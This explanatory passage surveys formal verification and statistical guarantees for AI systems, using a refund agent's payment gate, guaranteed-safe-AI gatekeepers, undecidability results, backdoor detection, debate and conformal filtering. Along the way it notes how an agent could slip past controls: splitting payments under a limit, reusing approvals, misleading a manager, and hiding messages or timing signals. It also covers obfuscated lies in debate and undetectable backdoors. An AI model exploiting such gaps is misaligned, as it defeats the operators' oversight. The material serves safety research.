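Proofs can cover more than stability when somebody can write the desired behaviour as a formula, such as the rules for collision advice or the limit on the fraud score. Current tools can easily handle a network with a dozen inputs and a few hundred neurons, so the shop could probably prove that every order of $20 to $50 returned within 30 days scores below 0.5. The proof would guarantee that the network never falsely accuses an honest customer over such an order, but also that it never flags a fraudulent one, so a thief who learned of the proof would know which orders to place.

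## Proving the surrounding software and the effects in the world

Nobody can yet prove much about the weights of a large language model, but the program that carries out the model's commands can be a few lines long. A proof about one such program, the refund agent's payment gate, can establish property (a), the $500 payment limit.

### The payment gate

In simplified form, the gate handles each request to pay an amount for an order as follows:

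1. If the amount is $500 or less, send the payment to the bank.
2. If it is more, look for an earlier approval for the same order and at least the same amount. If there is one, send the payment.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

The specification is that for every payment p that the gate sends,

amount(p) ≤ 500, or there is an approval a with order(a) = order(p), amount(a) ≥ amount(p) and time(a) < time(p).

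The gate contacts the bank only in steps 1 and 2, so the proof has two cases. When the gate sends money in step 1, it has just checked that the amount is at most $500, so the first half of the specification is true. When it sends money in step 2, it has just found an approval that meets all three conditions, so the second half is true. The proof does not depend on the model's behavior, so the specification would hold even if the model were mistaken, under an attacker's control or trying to steal.

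However, the specification allows many actions that the operator would not want. The agent could pay out $4,990 on one order without approval by making ten payments of $499. It could also use one approval for $600 five times, because the specification does not make an approval expire once the gate has used it. And it could get an approval by giving a manager a false account of the case.

The operator can close the first two gaps with a stricter rule that limits payments without approval to a total of $500 per order and makes each approval cover one payment. This rule is harder to prove because the gate has to track earlier payments. If two requests for $300 arrive at the same moment, two copies of the gate may both read a total of zero and both pay. The gate therefore has to lock the order's record while it checks and pays, and the proof has to cover every way the steps of simultaneous requests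 can interleave.

Even then, the agent could pay $499 on each of 1,000 orders. Capping total payments without approval at $200,000 a day would limit the shop's daily loss to that amount, but might also stop honest refunds in the week after Christmas. No version of the rule ensures that customers were owed the money, because the gate can look up orders and approvals but can't check whether a coat arrived torn.

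### Proofs written by a language model

Until recently, proofs about real software took so much expert work that few organisations attempted them. In the best-known example, specialists spent years proving that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. That code is about 8,700 lines long.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that a language model can do most of this work. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

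Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a library large numbers of random inputs to check whether any of them cause a crash. A passed test shows only that the library did not crash on the inputs it received. Anthropic and Theorem automatically converted the tests into specifications that cover every input up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. The proven property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not cover them all.

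The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, though another account puts the total at a billion. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Nobody will read all of this or needs to, because the proofs are written for Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step.

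Trying to prove that a program never crashes also reveals the places where it can crash. Claude found hundreds of bugs this way that fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow (a common kind of security hole) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

The guarantee covers only the library's chosen entry points. It applies to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use, running in a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. The theorem does not strictly apply to a shop that uses the same library on an Intel processor, because the machine code is different.

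*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) explains an advantage of working with compiled code. A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler translated the code correctly, and compilers have many bugs. A proof about the machine code doesn't depend on the compiler, and one model of the processor works for programs in any language. But the models of the processor and of Linux are large, and somebody has to check that they match the real ones.

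The most important limit on a proof is the choice of property to prove. A payment gate could pay every refund twice and still exit normally each time. This is a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks a rule its developers took for granted and may never have written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. These methods only search for logic bugs, so finding none does not prove that there are none.

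Proofs can establish more when a program already has a written specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format.

The same methods could protect the software that runs AI models, such as the programs that store a model's weights and deliver its answers. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure that infrastructure. If the refund agent ran on a verified operating system and database, the payment gate's proof would no longer have to assume that those two components work correctly. The agent's replies would not improve, since a secure server can still run a model that gives dangerous advice.

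### Writing the right specification

When proofs took years, specialists spent much of that time working out what to prove, and other researchers then checked the result. A language model can now produce the program, the specification and the proof in an afternoon, and perhaps nobody reads the specification. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand, and wants people to stop using that phrase and instead state which properties of which program a proof covers, and what that proof assumes.

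Most software has no agreed statement of what to prove. Mathematicians seldom have this problem with a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement has been agreed since 1859.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two ways a valid proof can fail to support the claim based on it. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of service, but most of the evidence they cite comes from academic studies.

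A proof may concern a description of the program that does not match the program itself. Researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the program. Translating the code by fixed rules, or proving properties of the compiled program as Anthropic and Theorem did, avoids this error.

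Second, the specification may not express what people want. In one test, researchers gave a language model the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model translated the statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another study, an agent produced graduate-level statements that Lean accepted 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. When language models wrote specifications for programs, other language models judging those specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

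The payment gate could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an engineer writes a $500 limit as 50,000, assuming that amounts are in cents, but the bank's software reads them as dollars. The gate will allow payments of up to $50,000 without approval, even though the proof is valid.

An operator can test a specification before relying on it. For the gate, staff could list sequences of payments that it must allow and others that it must refuse, including ten payments of $499, a reused approval and a payment of $501. The specification is too weak if it permits a sequence that should be refused, and too strict if it forbids one that should be allowed. A second team should write the lists, since the people who wrote the specification will probably overlook the same cases. Like any testing, this can miss errors, but a three-line specification is much easier to test than a program or a language model.

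The difficulty increases as software gets closer to its users. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what an engine should do, but what makes a seat good depends partly on taste. The same is true of the refund agent's replies.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend proofs from software to an AI system's effects in the world. Their approach has three parts:

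- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Consider an AI system that controls the cooling of a cold store, where the goods must stay within 5 degrees of a target temperature. The store also has a simple backup controller. Let d be the distance from the target in degrees. The world model consists of two statements:

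- Under any setting of the equipment, the temperature changes by at most 2 degrees a minute.
- Under the backup controller, d after one minute is at most 0.8d + 1.

The specification is that d never exceeds 5. A guard program reads the temperature every minute and lets the AI system choose the setting if d is at most 3. Otherwise, the guard switches to the backup controller.

The proof has two cases. If d is at most 3, it can be at most 3 + 2 = 5 a minute later, whatever the AI system does. If d is between 3 and 5, the backup controller is running, and d can be at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 a minute later. A store that starts within 5 degrees is therefore within 5 degrees at every later reading. Covering the moments between readings requires a slightly stricter model. Like the proof for the payment gate, this proof doesn't require any analysis of the AI system.

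Engineers call this arrangement a simplex architecture. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, uses it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) to answer the objection that proofs about the world can cover only a short time ahead. Ammann points out that the verifier only needs to look far enough ahead to confirm that the backup controller can still recover; in the cold store, one minute is enough.

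Some questions are too hard for a guard to settle by itself. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests in a comment on Ammann's post that the AI system should then supply a proof with its solution. The guard, which he calls a gatekeeper, would only need to check the proof, which usually takes far less work than finding it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they give, and Ammann describes part of the scale. At levels 8 and 9, a verifier proves a sound bound, for example that the probability of a part exceeding 15 °C is at most 1%. At levels 6 and 7, the calculation would reach a correct bound if it ran long enough, but its current figure may be wrong because it has not yet found some of the ways the system can fail. Importance sampling has the same weakness when the modified model misses one type of failure. A proof can also establish a true-or-false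 statement, such as that two machines never run at the same time.

A proof can carry a probability from the world model to the guarantee, but that probability has to be established separately. Suppose the cold store stays within its limits unless somebody leaves the door open, and the operator wants to claim that the door is left open on at most 1 day in 10,000. By the rule of three, supporting this figure with 95% confidence from the store's own records would take 30,000 days, or 82 years, with no day on which the door was left open. A company with 1,000 similar stores could collect the same amount of evidence in a month.

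### Can anyone model people, viruses and machines?

The most detailed criticism of this programme comes from Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Dickson also accuses its advocates of promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach does not depend on a zero failure rate. That reply is a fair reading of Dalrymple and colleagues, but Dickson was also criticising an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro. That paper made much stronger claims, including that provably safe systems could counteract every one of a long list of catastrophic risks.

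Dickson's main objection is that nobody has an adequate model of the things that matter most, such as human bodies and minds. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to simulate an entire body at the level of molecules. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

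Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. The cold store's model gives only a limit on how fast the temperature can change, not a prediction of the temperature, and that is enough. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it includes everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that cannot. For viruses, Ammann suggests comparing each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which are designed to enter cells, but it would not require simulating a body.

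The reply is logically correct, but the example shows how hard soundness is to achieve. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a check that considered only attachment to proteins could pass a dangerous flu virus. A sequence can also do harm without infecting anyone, for example by encoding a toxin. To be sound, the model would have to include every route to harm, and biologists do not have a complete list. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such a model would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

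Omohundro proposes a more modest approach, in which a safety board keeps a list of permitted DNA sequences and a guard prevents the synthesis machine from making any others. As with the payment gate, experts decide what is safe, and the proof covers only the lookup. A proof of this kind is much more believable than one about infection, though the board would have to approve every new sequence before it could be made.

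Ammann, who advocates the approach, concedes most of the objection where it concerns people. She considers the approach unsuitable for problems that depend on what individuals do, unless averages over many people are enough. She also considers it unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. By her account, properties (b) and (c), on harmful replies and deception, are therefore outside the approach's scope.

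One way to limit what an AI system can do to people, without modelling them, is to restrict which answers it can give. A clever system might hide a message or a manipulation in an otherwise correct answer, so Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. The refund agent could work this way when it calculates an amount, if the shop's rules allow exactly one, but not when it writes to a customer, because thousands of different replies would be acceptable. One reader pointed out that a system could still send signals through its timing, by answering some questions faster than others.

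Dickson also objects that a proof about the world needs complete data about its starting state. Ammann's reply to this objection is stronger. The cold store's proof requires only that the temperature is within 5 degrees of the target. If the thermometer may be wrong by half a degree, the guard can switch to the backup controller half a degree earlier, with the specification tightened to match. This works because a small error in the data has a small effect. But for a conversation, or an epidemic in its first week, a range of starting states wide enough to be certain of containing the true one would allow both harmless and disastrous outcomes, so the verifier would have to reject almost every action.

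The last objection is that proofs don't carry over to physical machines. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers proved that its software had no internal design errors, but they did not prove that the lander would land or that a faulty transistor would not stop its computer. A buyer also can't easily tell whether the delivered machine is the one in the proof.

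Ammann answers the second part with cryptography. A digital signature can tie a proof to a particular program, and tamper-resistant hardware could show that a machine is running it. This would let the shop confirm that the gate on its server is the verified version, but it would not rule out a second route to the bank.

For the first part, Ammann relies on a monitor that switches to a backup controller when events don't match the world model. Suppose somebody leaves the cold store's door open and the temperature rises by 4 degrees in a minute, twice what the model allows. If the store started at its target temperature, the monitor would detect the problem at 4 degrees above target, before the goods reached their limit. If the store started 3 degrees too warm, the monitor would detect it at 7 degrees above target, after the goods had exceeded the limit. Switching to the backup may not help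 either if its proof assumes a closed door.

The guarantee depends on the world model, so monitoring is useful for checking whether the model still holds. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far when he says, in a comment on Ammann's post, that monitoring is an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. But he has a point that the word "guaranteed" suggests more than a proof with such conditions can give. He also complained in early 2025 that advocates stress well-understood, closed systems when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI when arguing that it is important. The concession about chatbots supports this complaint, since many of the systems that cause concern work through language.

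Ammann makes the more defensible claim that the approach is one part of a range of safety methods. The first Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research published in 2025, likewise uses a defence-in-depth model, in which several imperfect layers of protection back one another up. A guard with a proof is a good layer where the dangerous actions pass through a narrow channel, such as a payment, a valve or a DNA synthesiser.

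### How the British programme changed

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, and will end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

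In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected none of the applicants.

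By May 2026, Ammann had become the programme's director. In *Safeguarded AI*, she puts the budget that ARIA moved from training models to developing tools at £18 million. She also gives a second reason for the change, which is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to build software and infrastructure that can withstand attacks.

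The tools will be open-source, and work on them has four strands. Mathematicians are developing a common language for models that combine software, physical processes and uncertainty. Engineers are building a database in which many AI agents can work on proofs at once, and which accepts a theorem only if its proof passes checking. Other teams study how people can write and review specifications with AI's help, and how the public can have a say in which risks are acceptable. A separate part of the programme pays for applications, starting with cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for an application was a verified firewall for internet connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

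The choice of cybersecurity has a good precedent. In HACMS, a US military research programme of the 2010s, expert attackers tried for long periods to break into vehicles protected by verified software, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, but did not breach the verified parts. The obstacle then was the work each proof required, which language models have since reduced.

ARIA gave up the training strand before anyone had tried it, so the change of plan is not evidence that gatekeepers fail technically. But it does bring the programme closer to critics such as Hatfield-Dodds, who broadly supports using AI to produce verified software and denies only that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. A verified firewall would protect a water system from both human attackers and hostile AI, but it would not make any AI system less hostile.

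Ammann also expects that people will mostly have to trust "the specs and surrounding assumptions", since AI agents will write the proofs and a small program will check them. People will have to review those specifications, probably with help from the same kind of AI. The programme assumes that AI agents can help without anyone trusting them blindly. Ammann lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain steerable enough for this through 2030.

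## What can and cannot be checked in principle

Language models have made many proofs much easier to write, but theoretical computer science shows that some checks cannot be carried out by any procedure, and that others are possible but may take too long. Several recent papers conclude from these results that nobody can verify AI alignment, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support.

### Rice's theorem

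In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A behavioural property, such as "never pays over $500", depends on what a program does. "Contains no loop" is not behavioural, because it depends on how the code is written.

The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever pay over $500. For any program M that makes no payments, we can write a new program that runs M and then pays $600. The new program pays over $500 exactly when M stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

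*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this argument to a gatekeeper that reads an AI system's programs before they run. One example program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would mean proving the conjecture.

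Pérez-Acle also shows that some requirements are harder to check than others:

| Requirement | Can evidence always confirm a violation? | Can evidence always confirm compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret the program was given | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps (and a fixed number of customers) | Yes | Yes |

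Observing a program can show that it has done something forbidden, such as opening a safe, but cannot show that it never will. An information leak is harder to confirm, because output that seems to have stopped early may only be delayed.

The time limit in the last row makes every case decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps. But a checker that is much faster than this on every program must sometimes give a wrong answer or none. This is because a program can run the checker on itself and, if the verdict arrives early enough, do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

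### What does not follow

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, as with the payment gate.

A checker can also reject whatever it cannot prove safe. The Linux kernel does this with eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the kernel. The eBPF verifier rejects some harmless programs, so developers write theirs in a form it can verify. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a 2024 paper, likewise recommends building AI systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones.

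Difficult cases also seem to be rare among programs not designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30% and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A test of 128 steps caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. However, these results provide little evidence about programs written to deceive a gatekeeper.

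A neural network with fixed weights and a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a computer could try them all. In practice there are too many. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Verification can be undecidable only if something is unlimited, such as numerical precision or running time. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) cites a proof that verification is undecidable for transformers whose arithmetic may use any number of digits, but real models use a fixed number. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to Pérez-Acle's setting, unless its operator limits how long they run.

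### Does undecidability make alignment unverifiable?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI system infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. This is correct for an algorithm that must handle every possible system, but a developer needs to certify only one system.

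Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can settle the matter for one fixed, finite system, but argues that a useful guarantee must cover every finite hardware configuration. The paper cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Many individual statements of this kind can still be proved. For example, the payment gate's proof covers order databases of every finite size.

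A system that keeps changing itself can still have a lasting safety certificate. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have one, because it proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether the system's next change to itself will preserve safety. But safety can still be proved for particular systems. For example, if a program adds a word to its greeting every night and has no access to payments, its behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will never pay anybody. The theorem also allows a more capable system that accepts only updates that come with a proof of safety and otherwise keeps its old version, though such a system would miss some good updates.

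In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) acknowledges that worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Großmann also argues that human values conflict and change, so they don't define a single target. This explains better than Rice's theorem why nobody can prove property (c), that the agent never deceives a customer, because the theorem applies only to precisely defined properties.

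### Why exact verification of a ReLU network is hard

Deciding whether some allowed input makes a ReLU network give a forbidden output is an NP-complete problem. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, prove that the reachability problem for ReLU networks is both in NP and NP-hard. It is in NP because each ReLU neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. Given a list of which neurons do which, the problem reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and a computer can quickly tell whether they have a solution.

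The problem is as hard as any in NP because a network can represent a logical formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not A" is 1 − A, and "A or B" is 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), which is 0 only if both are false. If a formula consists of 100 such clauses, each with up to three variables, and the network adds up their values, the total is 100 only if every clause is true.

An input might also be a fraction such as 0.5, so the network calculates |x − ½| − ½ for each input x, which is zero only if x is 0 or 1. An exact verifier could then decide whether the formula can be true, an NP-complete problem, by checking whether any input makes all these values zero and the total 100. An earlier proof, from the team behind the verification tool Reluplex, did not exclude fractions properly, and Sälzer and Lange repaired it. They also show that the verification problem remains NP-complete for networks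 with only one layer.

One bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists claims that a network has no bad inputs as coNP-complete, which means that some true claims of this kind have no short proof of any kind unless NP and coNP are the same class.

Wurm also studies backdoor triggers, which are patterns that make a network misbehave on any input containing them. Finding a trigger is harder still, because checking that a single candidate works on every input is itself a verification problem. Under a standard complexity assumption, Wurm proves that a modest number of ordinary robustness checks cannot determine whether a trigger built from a fixed set of values exists.

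### What worst-case hardness predicts

NP-completeness means that no exact method can verify every network quickly unless P = NP, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular network will take. *Reluplex* (2017) could verify collision-avoidance networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle, and today's practical verifiers can handle much larger networks.

The number of neurons that a tool's bounds leave undecided predicts the difficulty of verification better than network size does, because each one can double the number of cases to check. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit.

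*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that some networks remain hard to verify exactly, on average, after random noise is added to every weight. Their difficulty therefore does not depend on exact weight values. The result assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems quickly. Because the proof adds noise to worst-case networks, it does not show that trained networks are hard to verify.

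### A tester who can only ask questions

Suppose one agent never fails, and another behaves identically except on a hidden set of requests that make up a share ε of the total. A tester who sends q random requests has at most a qε chance of hitting the hidden set. If the hidden set is 1 in 100 million requests and the tester sends 300,000, that chance is at most 0.3%. If no request hits the hidden set, the two agents give the same answers and the tester cannot tell them apart.

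Choosing each request based on earlier answers doesn't help if the hidden set could be anywhere, because a normal answer shows only that one request is outside it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves limits for both kinds of testing when q times ε is about 1 or less. It also shows that a tester with access to the model's internals can overcome these limits if those internals carry a clear enough signal of the hidden condition.

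The argument does not undermine a bound on the average failure rate. At a million requests a month, a hidden set of failure-triggering requests that makes up 1 in 100 million of the total would cause about one failure in eight years. The danger is that these requests become common after the test, for example because an attacker discovers a phrase that triggers the failure and sends it a thousand times a day.

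A flaw may also be deliberate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by querying it.

### Interactive proofs

A system can sometimes prove that each of its answers is correct, even to somebody who could not have found the answer. Suppose a tea taster claims that two teas taste different, but the person checking the claim cannot taste any difference. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose a tea, pours a cup and asks the taster which one it is. A taster who can tell the teas apart will always be right, while one who can't has about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row.

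This is an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a strong prover that it does not trust. It has two guarantees:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with a small probability, however powerful or dishonest the prover is.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained small transformers to give such proofs. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the proof consists of the numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The equation means that any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so no common divisor can be larger. No pair of numbers can make the verifier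 accept a wrong answer, so the soundness error is zero.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The ordinary model's 99.8% average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct. The best self-proving model was right slightly less often, but its user knows which 96% of its answers to rely on. The user must do without the other 4% or ask again, even though most of those answers are also correct.

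Amit and colleagues wrote the verifier by hand and needed a separate model for each task. Soundness is much harder to achieve when the verifier is learned from examples. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a learner that must identify the correct verifier among several candidates. If the learner is allowed both to accept faulty arguments and to reject good ones, the number of mistakes need only grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If it must never accept a faulty argument, it may wrongly reject good ones up to 999 times with 1,000 candidates.

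### Debate

Interactive proofs exist for a very wide range of mathematical problems, but the standard methods require the whole calculation to be written out mathematically. Whether a contract is fair or a reply is harmful depends on human judgement, which nobody can write out mathematically. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 partly for this reason. Two AI models take opposite sides, and a person judges only the point that decides their dispute. If one model claims that all 1,000 clauses of a contract are sound, the other can object to clause 612, and the person reads only that clause.

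Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, debate can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even when the solution relies on a human judge. In practice, according to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the two models must have equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them must be truthful. That last condition depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

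In a debate between two AI models, a dishonest model could split its argument into 1,000 steps, one of them false, in such a way that neither model can find the false step. An opponent that picks a step at random would then expose the error in only one of 1,000 debates on average. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) reduces this problem by having the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be true, so that it doesn't have to find the false one. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the method depends on a stability condition, which roughly means that small errors in these estimates must not change the conclusion.

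The person must also judge correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. If the reader of clause 612 misjudges such clauses 5% of the time, the verdict will be wrong about that often, however well the models argue.

Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough when the conclusion is robust, meaning it would not change if a small share of the human judgements did. The verifier can then spot-check the judgements. In their most efficient version for this case, the number of checks is roughly proportional to 1 divided by that share. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every calculation. If the conclusion depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all.

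### Which properties have a verifier

The properties best suited to checking have a fixed rule and a proof that is much easier to check than to find. Examples include common divisors, delivery schedules that must meet a list of constraints, and computer-checked mathematics. Property (a), the payment limit, is even simpler and needs no proof from the agent.

A verifier can check property (b), the limit on harmful replies, only against the review panel's judgements. Even then, interactive proofs would save little work. A target of 1 in 100,000 leaves a margin of at most about one reply in 100,000, so spot checks would again need roughly 100,000 human judgements. Debate could need far fewer because an opponent would point out the harmful replies, but only if it can find them and has a reason to report them.

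Even a definition of deception might not make property (c) checkable, because a verifier that has only the agent's answers cannot always tell a lie from a mistake.

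## Keeping an error rate below its limit after release

No program can decide with certainty which replies are harmful, but the operator can put a filter between the refund agent and customers, or have the agent say "I don't know" and pass difficult requests to staff. Both options need a threshold. Statistical methods can be used to set one that keeps the error rate below a stated limit, provided that later cases resemble the test cases. After release, that condition can fail without anyone noticing.

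### Choosing a threshold with 999 examples

Suppose a filter gives each reply a score from 0 to 1 for how harmless it looks, and blocks every reply that scores at or below a threshold. The operator wants no more than 5% of harmful replies to get through. Split conformal prediction, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, sets the threshold in three steps:

1. Collect 999 harmful replies that played no part in building the filter.
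2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 950th smallest score as the threshold.

The next harmful reply gets through only if it scores higher than that, which puts it among the top 50 of the 1,000 replies. If the old replies and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability, the new reply is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Its chance of getting through is therefore 50 in 1,000, or 5%, and ties can only lower it. For n examples and a limit α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

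The argument holds even if the filter is poor. A filter that scored replies at random would still stop 95% of harmful ones, but it would also block about 95% of good ones.

If the agent writes one harmful reply in 5,000 and the filter lets 5% of those through, customers will see one harmful reply in 100,000, which is the limit in property (b). Finding the examples is hard, because at that rate the agent needs about five months of traffic to write 999 harmful replies. Staff could write some themselves, but these would not be exchangeable with the agent's own mistakes.

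The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 999 replies the operator might have collected. About 48% of such sets give a threshold that lets more than 5% through, though rarely more than 6.4%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that a particular threshold lets through no more than 5% should use the 961st smallest score instead. That threshold lets through 38 of the 999 examples, which puts the Clopper-Pearson upper bound below 5%.

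### Errors of different sizes, and many settings at once

Conformal risk control extends the method to errors that vary in size. Suppose the agent pays a refund by itself only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the loss is the share of the order's value that it wrongly pays out. The operator chooses the lowest threshold for which

(total loss on n test requests + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next request. With 999 requests and a limit of 5%, the total loss can be at most 49. This agrees with the filter, where 49 of the 999 examples score above the 950th. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the operator needs at least 99,999 requests even if none of them causes a loss.

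This formula requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, which may not hold when several settings interact. *Learn then Test*, a 2021 method by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, avoids this requirement. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of settings. With the stated confidence, every setting that passes is within the limit, so the operator can choose the one that blocks the fewest good replies. If the operator tests the settings in an order fixed beforehand, such as strictest first, and stops at the first failure, no correction is necessary.

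### Certified instructions for a guardrail

Many guardrails are general-purpose language models instructed to answer either "block" or "allow", so they have no score to adjust. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) therefore search for instructions that keep the share of missed attacks below a limit with 90% confidence.

The simpler method, CPS, generates 20 sets of instructions and tests them all on the same examples. The other, CRISP, rewrites the instructions after each result. Reusing test data to guide rewrites would normally invalidate the later results, so CRISP reveals only coarse information about each result and requires more confidence as the search goes on.

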